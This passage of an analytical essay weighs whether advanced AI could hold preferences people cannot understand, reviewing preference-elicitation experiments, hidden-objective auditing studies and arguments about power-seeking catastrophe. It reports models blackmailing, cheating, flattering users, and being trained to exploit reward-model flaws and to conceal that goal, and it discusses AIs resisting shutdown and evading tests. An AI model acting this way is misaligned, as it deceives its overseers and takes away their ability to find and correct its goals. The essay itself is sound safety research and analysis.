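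Yudkowsky and Soares offer a better reason to doubt that human writing gives AI human motives. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine training an AI to predict what your friend Alice does when she is angry. The AI may learn to imitate her without becoming angry itself, as an actress can. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement, adds that people probably learned to predict each other by using their own brains as a model, which may be why you wince when you see someone drop a rock on their toe. An AI must learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself, so it could understand suffering very well without wanting to prevent it.

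### The dispute over evidence

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book's argument is about what existing training methods produce, but the chapter contains almost no research on those methods. They count about 800 words of dialogue between two imaginary aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, Galvanic, and its AI, Mink. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and wrote the essay in response to critics of that aim.

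The supplement lists real cases, including a model that blackmailed people in a test, one that cheated on coding tasks, Grok praising Hitler, and ChatGPT flattering its users. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory of "alien drives" predicts these cases. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating, antisemitism and flattery are all distinctly human. Their reading is more natural as evidence about premise 4, because people need no new concept to understand why someone might flatter or cheat. Other examples in the supplement are odder. Two models talking to each other may drift into gibberish, and a model playing Minecraft kept walling players into a small box to "protect" them, but a confused mind with an ordinary goal can also behave strangely.

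Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change a brain only through the genome, which would fit in less than a gigabyte and contains nothing a person learns in life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like the way a person learns, which can be quite predictable. A child who grows up where everyone thinks charging interest on loans is wrong will very probably think so too.

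Finer control makes it easier to get the right behaviour in training, but it doesn't overcome the problem in the table. If two sets of weights give the same outputs throughout training, they get the same score, however precisely the program can adjust them. *Human Values Are Contingent* argues that culture shapes people as it does only because of how human brains respond to it, so developers cannot raise an AI like a child and expect the same result. The two sides therefore disagree less about what gradient descent does than about how the network itself affects what it learns.

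Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that no observation could prove the theory wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares say a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it acted friendly, and most goals that could produce friendly role-playing would turn out badly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker poisoned the home-made cookies they brought to the office. Perhaps most of the possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous, but it would be silly to suspect poison without specific evidence of a plot.

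As the comparison shows, the number of possible motives is no reason for suspicion. But you trust your colleague partly because you know a great deal about what people want, the kind of shared assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say every observer needs. Nobody yet knows as much about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also propose testing their theory by putting models in strange and stressful situations to see whether the models' drives diverge. Because the theory makes a prediction about such situations, it could be shown to be wrong. For the test to be fair, they would have to say in advance which results would count against the theory, and treat good behaviour under pressure as evidence too.

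### Values that capable minds might share

Some writers think that the details of training will matter less as AI becomes more capable, because any sufficiently intelligent mind will be drawn to certain values. If people already understand those values, premise 4 would be false for the most capable AIs. But this would follow only if the AIs held those values as *final* preferences. An AI that merely found them useful might still want something incomprehensible for its own sake.

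In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen makes an argument about final preferences that starts from the difficulty of defining a paperclip. It is unclear, for example, whether a staple counts, or a clip 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper. Petersen argues that programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so an AI with a complicated goal would have to learn the details.

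People seem to improve their final goals, as Scrooge does when he comes to value company over money. But it is not obvious how a person or an AI could learn a final goal. If the learner has a reason to revise the goal, whatever supplies that reason seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen argues that people start with vague goals and make them more specific, checking how well each version fits their other goals and beliefs.

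An AI doing this would have to consider its future. Because it could copy and rewrite itself, there would be no sharp line between a later version of itself and a separate descendant pursuing the same goal. Petersen thinks it would likewise see its makers as earlier stages of one continuing project, and would use their purposes to fill in the details of its own. It would then make paperclips that people could use. Because its makers' goals are also connected to other people's, it would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen regards as very close to ethical reasoning.

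He gives this about a 30 per cent chance of being true of superintelligences in general. He also admits it may not apply to an AI whose goal is simple enough for programmers to specify exactly, such as making clips of a certain alloy, shape and size.

The hardest step to accept in Petersen's argument is the one from what an AI's makers intended to what the AI wants. People know that evolution produced them, but most would rather love a few children than spend their lives donating to sperm or egg banks. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* uses this example to argue that a mind revises its preferences according to the ones it already has. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will notice that wanting them leads to more of them, and see no reason to stop wanting them. Petersen could reply that an AI's makers have purposes it can consult, whereas evolution had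 none. But the AI would consult them only if it already cared what its makers meant, and training may have failed to make it care. If Petersen is right, an AI's final preferences would develop from human ones, and people could probably understand at least their outline.

In May 2026 Zsolt Tanko argued that any superintelligence would have to value truth, beauty and goodness, though he did not claim that this would make it safe. In his view, it would value truth because its plans would need true beliefs to work, and beauty because elegant theories and designs tend to be simpler and work in more situations. To keep itself going, it would also have to tell what is good for it from what is bad, and Tanko thinks a general concern with goodness would follow from this.

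Tanko's reasons for truth and beauty are about usefulness, so they support only instrumental preferences. He argues that goodness would be more than a tool, because the habit of seeing things as good or bad would eventually shape all the agent's thinking. But an agent can judge everything by whether it helps or harms the agent itself, without caring about anyone else. Even an AI that wanted only cheesecakes would have a standard of good, and the argument shows only that a superintelligence would have some such standard.

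Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered arguments of this type in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*. People investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom because they feel curious. A mind without that feeling could notice that such investigations are often useful, estimate how valuable the information might be, and go and look, all without wanting knowledge for its own sake. The pleasure of curiosity wouldn't tempt it to acquire the feeling, either. You open car doors to get into cars, and would have little reason to take a pill that made you love opening them.

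They admit, however, that a language model's instrumental preferences might become partly final, so that it values some useful strategies for their own sake, as people do. Someone who drives to the same grocery shop a hundred times may grow fond of the route and miss it after moving away.

The 2026 forum post that predicts competition will favour intelligence relies on this kind of change. It develops the philosopher Nick Land's idea that final values are instrumental values that selection has exaggerated. Intelligence helps with almost everything, so the post predicts that the most successful agents will end up wanting intelligence itself. An agent that wanted paperclips would also have to keep translating "paperclip" into its latest theory of physics, which would put it at a disadvantage against rivals that wanted only to become more capable.

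This argument does concern final preferences, but competition has the same limitation as training, because it selects agents for what they do. An agent that loves paperclips and sees that it must first outgrow its rivals will pursue intelligence just as eagerly as one that loves intelligence. Selection could favour the second agent only because the first has to remember what a paperclip is, and that burden is probably tiny for an agent that can redesign itself. An agent might also win early and face no more rivals, which the post calls the real crux. Its answer is that staying in control of everything would take endless thought, but that too is a reason to use intelligence, not to want it for its own sake.

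If useful strategies do sometimes become final preferences, the result could support premise 4 or count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants code to use memory elegantly because this once helped it in training, and any programmer could understand that preference. But AlphaZero learned useful patterns that its own researchers struggled to put into words. If training made an AI want such a pattern for its own sake, the AI would have a final preference that nobody could yet state, even though its developers had rewarded it only for being useful.

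## What tests of current AI systems show

No researcher has yet reported a trained model with a preference that people cannot state. This is only weak evidence that no such model exists, because the preference would be hard to notice. But language models make choices orderly enough to study, so experiments can test how their preferences change as they become more capable, and whether people can discover a preference that a model conceals.

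### Choosing between 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured the first option, and repeated the questions because a model's answers can vary. The list contains 124,750 possible pairs, so they concentrated on those likely to be most informative.

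They then looked for a set of values that would explain the answers. Each outcome $x$ gets an average value $\mu(x)$ and a spread $\sigma(x)$, which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma(x)^2+\sigma(y)^2}}.$$

Here $z$ is the gap between the two averages divided by the combined spread, and the cumulative bell curve $\Phi$ converts $z$ into a probability. If the average values of $x$ and $y$ are 1 and 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76 per cent of the time. The better such values predict answers that the researchers did not use to fit them, the more orderly the model's preferences are.

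The researchers found that preferences became more orderly as models became more capable, as measured by a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The fitted values predicted the choices of stronger models more accurately. Stronger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model choosing at random between each pair would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1 per cent.

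Larger models also showed clearer signs of instrumental preferences. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two endings. In larger models, the value of a starting situation more closely matched the value of the endings it was likely to lead to. The match disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, so the models seem to have valued the starting situations partly for their consequences.

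All this assumes that a model chooses what it values more, apart from random error. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, since the same answers would fit a model that always chose what it valued less. The researchers also trained simple programs to estimate an outcome's value from a model's internal activity, and these programs were more accurate for larger models. That suggests the rankings correspond to something inside the model, though it cannot show which end of the scale the model prefers.

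### What the models seemed to value

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people. If asked directly, it might deny valuing one nationality above another.

Probably nobody at OpenAI intended or expected these preferences, and it took thousands of questions to find them. This supports the claim that people may fail to anticipate what an AI wants, but it doesn't support premise 4, because anyone can understand what it means to value one nationality more than another.

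The exchange rates also need careful interpretation. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value of saving $N$ lives is $a \ln N + b$, where $b$ depends on whose lives they are and $a$ measures how much the number matters. If $a$ is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between their citizens is

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}.$$

Dividing by a small $a$ can turn a slight preference into a large exchange rate. Suppose $a$ is 0.1, $b$ is 0.23 higher for Japan than for the United States, and all the spreads are 1. The model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 56 per cent of the time, but the exchange rate would be ten American lives to one Japanese life. An extreme rate can therefore mean either that nationality strongly affects a model's choices or that the number of people who live barely affects them.

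The numbers also change with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (*LLMs Contain Multitudes*, 2026) gave five models 50 outcomes like those in the earlier study. In some trials, the model had to choose as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. In others, it saw only the question.

The broad order of the outcomes barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order. But about 61 per cent of outcomes moved significantly between at least two contexts, and for a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their fitted values was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

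A person might also argue for something in a school essay that they would not choose in life. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its estimate of what the user expects. Either way, an observer who knew the model's answers in one setting could mispredict its choices in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the most sensitive to context, and the smallest model the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but this result suggests that more capable models do not necessarily have more uniform preferences across tasks.

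### Choices with consequences

Choosing between imaginary outcomes has no consequences for a model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. They chose the short version more often when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

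In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers also let the models write whatever they liked. The models mostly wrote essays about subjects such as memory and attention, and a program classified 84 per cent of the essays as "contemplative". The researchers then wrote questions that would lead to similar answers, and nearly every model preferred these to every category of question that people had actually asked.

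Wang and colleagues think many of these preferences have no obvious source in training. For instance, the models disliked tedious work, even though developers reward them for doing it because customers want help with it. The models also disliked real-estate tasks, for no apparent reason. The researchers could not test the models before their final stages of training, so they could not trace where these preferences came from.

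Someone who knows that a model avoids real-estate tasks can describe that preference and use it to predict the model's choices without knowing how the model acquired it. But "real estate" is a label that people put on the tasks, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models may respond to some other feature that tends to go with it. That feature could be something ordinary, such as dull paperwork, or something people have no concept of. The results could look the same either way, with the human label predicting the model's choices fairly well but failing in a few cases.

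The study partly confirms that more capable models tend to have more orderly preferences. When models chose between questions, circular preferences became rarer as capability increased, with a correlation of −0.67. This was partly because weaker models often picked an option for its position. When the researchers excluded the models that did this most, the correlation for questions was −0.60. For work tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

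Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they seemed to prefer. The researchers first ranked outcomes for each of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94 per cent of choices not used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that was high or low in that model's ranking. Other models compared the entries without knowing which reward each writer had been offered.

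| First version | Second version | How often the first version won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked reward | Low-ranked reward | 51.2% |
| Strong plea to do well | No plea | 76.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause as the reward | No stated reward | 40.5% |

The first result is too close to 50 per cent to distinguish from chance. The models were capable of better work, since a plea improved it. The reward also affected their work, which was worse when winning would fund something harmful. But their rankings made no detectable difference to how well they wrote.

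That is a serious problem for the view that the fitted values are goals driving everything a model does, but it doesn't show that the values have no effect. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the item they valued most more than 60 per cent of the time. So the rankings seem to predict what a model will pick when it has to choose, but not how hard it will work to get it.

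### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked a small group of acquaintances in neuroscience and machine learning to rank 60 AI models, living creatures, famous people and organisations. Some ranked them by intelligence, and others by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals would explain their behaviour. Within each category, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

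The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein suggested another explanation for the result. People may find it harder to understand what a more intelligent creature is trying to do, so they may mistake its plans for confusion and rate it as less coherent.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with a measurement. They gave models tasks with known right answers many times over and split the errors into two parts. *Bias* is the error in a model's average answer, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around that average. With squared errors,

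$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. One model always outputs 13, while another outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, which comes entirely from bias in the first model and entirely from variance in the second. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

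Models made less consistent errors the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This was partly because harder questions require more thought. But even on the *same* question, errors were less consistent in long attempts than in short ones, though accuracy was about the same. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

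A model's error-incoherence can rise even when its answers scatter less. If squared bias falls from 60 to 2 and variance falls from 40 to 8, error-incoherence doubles from 40 to 80 per cent. The commercial models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, are well behind the best models of late 2026.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they think the training objectives for their tasks were well chosen, and they worry that where developers have rewarded the wrong thing, bias (consistent error) would come to dominate as models improve. Yudkowsky and Soares have that situation in mind when they argue that many different drives could earn the same reward, so the experiments do little to rule out their scenario.

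The method also cannot detect a goal that nobody has thought of, because it measures only how far a model's answers are from a target that people chose. It does avoid the main weakness of the survey, since the researchers know the right answers and don't have to guess what the model is trying to do.

Stronger models have more orderly preferences but, on some tasks, less consistent errors. Both can be true, just as a golfer can know which hole to aim for and still miss in a different direction each time. The forced choices test whether a model ranks outcomes consistently, while the *Hot Mess* experiments test whether its errors are consistent when it attempts a task.

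### Breadth

Premise 1 is about breadth, the range of preferences an agent can hold, which neither kind of consistency measures. A cow that ranks its four situations from best to worst has perfectly consistent preferences. A farmer whose preferences among eight situations are circular is less consistent, but those preferences can depend on a tax return, which the cow cannot conceive of.

One result in *Utility Engineering* comes close to measuring breadth. Larger models expressed a more definite preference between outcomes that smaller models treated as roughly equal. If the smaller models could not tell those outcomes apart, greater capability added new preferences, as premise 1 predicts. But the smaller models may have understood the difference and had no preference between them, or may have been too inconsistent for any preference to show. Because people wrote the list of outcomes the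 models chose from, the experiment also could not reveal a preference about anything its designers had no words for.

Wang and colleagues found another possible sign of breadth. When they gave models free time with a computer and a web browser, the more capable ones covered more topics per session, with a correlation of 0.56. But the more capable models also took more turns, while some weaker ones had trouble with the tools and stopped early. Longer sessions would cover more topics anyway, and a model can visit a topic without having a new kind of preference.

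Developers' own tests are narrower. Anthropic publishes a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each major release. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos, like the 2025 card for Claude 4, tested preferences between tasks on five dimensions: how helpful, harmful, difficult and urgent a task was, and how much agency it gave the model. Trhlik and colleagues write that in the tests Anthropic reported in April 2026, preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. Researchers may be able to learn from five dimensions whether a model prefers harmless work, but they can learn almost nothing about the range of things it could want.

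Nobody seems to have measured breadth in the sense that premise 1 requires. To do that, researchers would have to count the distinctions that affect a model's choices, including those they didn't think of in advance. They could look for patterns in the model's internal activity, alter them one at a time, and record which alterations change what it chooses. Repeating this with models of different strengths would test whether the number of such patterns grows with capability. Researchers could also try to describe each pattern in ordinary words, and any they couldn't describe would be possible examples of what premise 2 describes.

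Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences among the 500 outcomes, and suggested that this was because the models had learned from much the same text. This similarity makes it less likely that each new model will value familiar things in its own bizarre way. The study did not measure preferences about anything not on the list.

### Finding a planted goal

To test whether people can discover a model's goal, researchers need to know the goal already. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a model to have a goal they had chosen.

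Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a program that predicts how highly people would rate each answer. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it made no sense. Further training taught the language model to exploit most of the flaws and to hide its reason for doing so. It also exploited flaws left out of this further training, which suggests that it was pursuing a high score and had not just learned a list of habits.

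Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. The three teams that could examine its internal activity and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. Searching the training data might help less with a model trained in the ordinary way, because the data may not include any document that describes the goal the model acquired.

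Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the same goal. At first, it would admit to exploiting the flaws. After being trained to conceal this, it almost never admitted it, even when an automated interrogator had already been told the secret. Two techniques that had sometimes worked on the original model also failed: having it write the user's next message, and having it complete a text about an assistant that behaved strangely.

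Sheshadri and colleagues then looked inside the model and found a pattern of activity that appeared when it recommended films for no reason, wrote numbers with needless decimal places or urged people to vote, all of which served the planted goal. But in the original Llama, the same pattern had also appeared in response to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and were unsure whether the pattern would have helped an auditor who didn't know.

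A larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used 56 models, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. Through ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The rate rose to 58 per cent with the most useful tool, which had a third model write many openings for the audited model to complete.

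Tools for looking inside a model helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best methods that used only text. One tool, designed to push a model's activity towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Even when a tool could uncover useful evidence, the auditor sometimes didn't use the tool, couldn't pick out the important results, or drew the wrong conclusion from them.

The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that had learned it from example conversations. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in 86.6 per cent of attempts on the easiest group. Most of the tool's benefit disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and had the more effective training in concealment. It is therefore hard to know how well auditors would do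 with preferences that nobody planted. The post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* acknowledges that artificial behaviours may be unrepresentative for this reason.

People also already understand a planted goal, because they had to describe it or give examples of it to plant it. When auditors find the goal, they show that people can uncover some understandable preferences that a model conceals. When they miss it, they support a version of premise 3, since even an easily stated preference can escape them. Neither result tests premise 2, because if a model had a preference that nobody could state, the researchers could not have written down an answer to check the auditors' guesses against.

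Outside such experiments, nobody has a known answer to check a conclusion against. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated misconduct by OpenAI's agents. They had to infer the agents' motive from records and could report only what it seemed to be. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

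### When the auditor is weaker

The argument concerns an observer less capable than the agent, but the best-known auditing experiments reverse this relationship. In *AuditBench*, the auditor was almost certainly more capable than the models it investigated. Most of the results come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Llama scored 14 on the index of general ability that Wang and colleagues used, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older relative of the auditor, scored 19. The human teams in the 2025 experiment also had little reason to fear that the model would outwit them. These auditors still missed some simple goals, which makes it harder to be confident that weaker auditors would do well.

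*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) is more relevant because some of its automated auditors were smaller than the models they scored for safety. Stronger auditors generally gave safe models lower scores, while models without their usual safeguards scored badly regardless of the auditor. A weak auditor may therefore recognise a blatantly unsafe model but score one with subtler faults too highly. However, the lower scores don't prove that the stronger auditors were more accurate, and the strongest auditor scored all the safe models so similarly that they were hard to tell apart.

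*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports a separate test of nine AI auditors, in which the more capable ones tended to be better at spotting sabotage. The test can't show that capability was the cause, because the group of models was small and they were related.

None of these experiments shows how an audit for hidden *preferences* gets worse as the capability gap widens. Researchers could find out by planting the same goal in models of increasing strength and having the same auditor examine each one. That would test premise 3 for goals people can describe. Testing premise 2 as well would require a goal that depends on a concept the auditor lacks but the experimenters can detect.

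Researchers could use chess to test whether a weaker system can understand a stronger one's preferences. Schut and colleagues found patterns in AlphaZero that a much weaker version of the program could not learn. Researchers could train a strong chess program to seek positions with one of those patterns for their own sake, even when this lowered its chances of winning, and test how well the weaker version predicted its moves. They could then give the weaker version more examples, better tools or an explanation from the stronger program, and measure which helped. This way, people could measure an observer's failure to understand a preference even if they could not put the preference into words themselves.

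## How the argument bears on catastrophic risk

A chess program could have a preference that a weaker program never managed to understand, and nobody would come to harm. An incomprehensible preference leads to catastrophe only if several other things are true as well:

- The AI acts on the preference.
- It has enough power to change the world a great deal, or can get it.
- The outcome it wants, or its way of getting there, is terrible for people.
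- People fail to stop it in time.

Premises 1 to 4 establish none of these conditions. In one experiment, seven language models wrote no better when they could win an outcome they ranked highly, so a model can have a preference that makes little difference to what it does. An AI that wanted only to study prime numbers would act on its preference, but it would need little power and hurt nobody. Incomprehensibility matters mainly to the last condition, because people are less likely to stop something they can't predict.

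*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the standard case for catastrophe into six claims about the years up to 2070: (1) people will be able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what they could do with power; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but look good enough to use; (4) some of the systems people use will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control of its future; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith first estimated the chance that all six are true at about 5 per cent, then raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

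None of the six claims requires an AI to have preferences that people cannot understand. Such preferences would be one reason to believe the third claim, but an ordinary mistake in an AI's goal would be enough to make it true.

### Catastrophe from an ordinary goal

A paperclip maximiser's goal is easy to understand. It is dangerous because it would use metal, energy and land that people need, and because it would have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. An AI that wanted something no human could describe might have the same reasons to take resources and prevent a shutdown.

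However, people would get less warning from the second AI. Conitzer observes that in most stories about AI disasters, the victims could have foreseen what happened and wonder how they missed something so obvious. He thinks the victims of a real superintelligence might not be able to work out what had happened to them, even afterwards.

An engineer who reads the instruction "make as many paperclips as possible" can object before anyone runs the program. If the program is already running, people who know its goal can guess which resources it will try to acquire next and tell whether an attempt to correct the goal has worked. Objecting, predicting and checking corrections are all harder for people who cannot state the goal.

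Knowing what an AI wants also makes it possible to bargain with it. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who cares only about his bank balance. This need not cause trouble, because Carlsmith pays Bob for the work, keeps him away from the company's account and relies on the law to discourage theft. Carlsmith can keep Bob away from the account without knowing what Bob wants, but he needs to know that Bob wants money in order to motivate him with pay. People could offer an AI with incomprehensible preferences more computing power, which is useful for almost any goal, but that would make the AI more dangerous.

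How much risk incomprehensibility adds depends on how good people are at finding goals they can understand. In *AuditBench*, the auditor missed the planted behaviour in 42 per cent of attempts, even with its best tool. If auditors missed understandable dangerous goals at the same rate, and always missed those they had no concepts for, an incomprehensible goal would be about 2.4 times as likely to go undetected. If they missed only 1 per cent of understandable goals, it would be 100 times as likely. While audits are as unreliable as they were in *AuditBench*, understandable goals that nobody notices are a large part of the problem, and incomprehensible goals would become the main worry only if audits got much better.

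### Why understanding may stay hard

Engineers can predict how a bridge will behave because they know the physics and designed the bridge part by part. Neural network developers choose a network's size and training method, then run experiments to find out what they have made. Carlsmith points out that they can train a larger and more profitable network without understanding the previous one, so research on what happens inside networks may not keep up.

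He doesn't think that such research would entirely solve the problem even if it did keep up. An agent far more sophisticated than its makers might consider options that no human would, and understand physical and social processes that humans don't. Even someone who knew how all its parts worked might find it hard to predict. As with Deep Blue, this is mostly a reason to expect surprising actions rather than incomprehensible final preferences.

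An AI might also mislead the people testing it. Carlsmith repeats a story about the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop the simulated organisms he was studying from reproducing too fast. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured the new organism in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. Ofria then varied the test environment so that they couldn't recognise it, and they evolved to reproduce quickly only some of the time, so some of them got through. The organisms got past the test even though they had no intelligence and Ofria knew exactly what they would do if he let them.

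Engineers have made most technologies safe by learning from accidents. When a bridge collapses, the damage is limited and engineers can study the wreckage. People often learn new concepts by investigating what went wrong, as doctors did with many diseases. Carlsmith compares a power-seeking AI to an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory and gets harder to contain as it spreads. If people could not recover from their first serious mistake with an AI, they would have no chance to learn new concepts from it.

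### Ants that get what they ask for

The danger discussed so far comes from an AI that wants something different from what people want. In his chapter on ants, Conitzer instead supposes that a superintelligence would follow human instructions, and argues that people might still be unable to give it sensible ones.

He makes the case through seven short memoirs by humans who do what ants would want, as far as ants have concepts for it. In one of them, the humans farm anteaters for the pleasure of killing them. An obvious way to prevent that is to limit what the humans may do. Conitzer tries several limits, and each time a disease arrives:

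| What the humans may do | What happens when the ants fall ill |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and fighting anteaters | The humans never learn what an infection is, and carry on with their tasks |
| Study the world in their spare time, but act as before | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants, and do nothing about it |
| Give the ants information, but not intervene | They can tell the ants where food is, but cannot explain an infection |
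| Act on what they learn, but only in ways ants would recognise | They steer infected ants away from the colony, but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |

The rules that prevent anteater farms also prevent medicine, because the ants understand neither. In another memoir, the ants instead protect the things they care about most. Humans may do anything except alter an ant hill or its surroundings. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to defend the ants against disease, meteorites and the ageing sun. The ants stay on Earth without knowing what a planet is. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to settle on other planets, even in slightly different ant hills.

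The example of the farmer and the cow shows why instructions fail in this way. Suppose the cow could give the farmer one order and asked for hay in the barn and an open gate. Two of the farmer's eight situations satisfy the order, one with the tax return filed and one without. If the farmer also tracked 20 other yes-or-no facts that meant nothing to the cow, more than two million situations would satisfy it. One of those facts might be whether the farmer had signed a contract to sell the cow, and the contract would be signed in half of those situations.

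Instructions between people also leave millions of details open. These gaps usually do no harm, because whoever carries out the instructions has a good idea of what the other person would object to. A farmer who cared what the cow wanted would not sign the contract. But an AI in the farmer's position would often have to judge what people would want in situations they could not imagine.

In Conitzer's last memoir, humans have set up a Council to judge what ants would want. The Council long ago gave up discussing these questions with the ants. After some controversy, it decided that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly. The narrator is helping to build the spaceship. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what the ants would want in this case, since an ant that understood relativity would be a very different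 creature. Lewis's account of value has a similar problem if people would have to become different before they could appreciate a posthuman value. The Council could simply try to give ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but it would then be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

Conitzer thinks that if there are objective facts about right and wrong, people might be more comfortable leaving such decisions to a superintelligence, because it would be more likely than humans to discover those facts. But they might not like what it discovered. In his example, the right thing to do is to fill the universe with a society of lizards and let humanity gradually die out.

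Some of the outcomes in the memoirs are worse for the ants than others. Conitzer says that if the ants understood the anteater farms, they would rather have no humans around. The fungus would presumably have killed the colonies even without humans, so the limits on the humans deprived the ants only of help they might have had. Conitzer allows that people might settle for an arrangement like one of these. If so, his argument shows that people may have to choose between a superintelligence's most valuable help and safety from plans they can't understand, but not that an obedient superintelligence would be a catastrophe.

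### Whether the gap will be that large

All this assumes that a superintelligence would be as far above humans as humans are above ants. Conitzer suspects that many researchers who work on controlling AI don't have such a system in mind. They may expect AI to be smarter than people in every respect, but with reasoning that people could still follow given enough effort and help.

He considers two reasons why the gap might stay that small. The first is that human intelligence is already near a limit, which he finds implausible given how recently humans appeared. The second is that language, culture and help from AI will let people understand ever more. He finds this more plausible, but sees no good reason to be confident that people can eventually understand everything important. He has some doubt because people still have little intuitive feel for quantum physics a century after its development.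 This is weak evidence, because physicists use quantum theory to make extremely accurate predictions whether or not they find it intuitive, and people would mainly need predictions to oversee an AI.

Conitzer considers an uneven gap more realistic than a small one. AI might greatly exceed people in some ways, such as speed or engineering skill, but understand the world less well in others. Such an AI could release an organism that killed everyone, either by accident or because somebody told it to, even if it couldn't think of a new scientific theory or keep itself running for a year. This could happen before any superintelligence exists, and it wouldn't require the AI to have preferences that people couldn't understand.

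### What people could predict anyway

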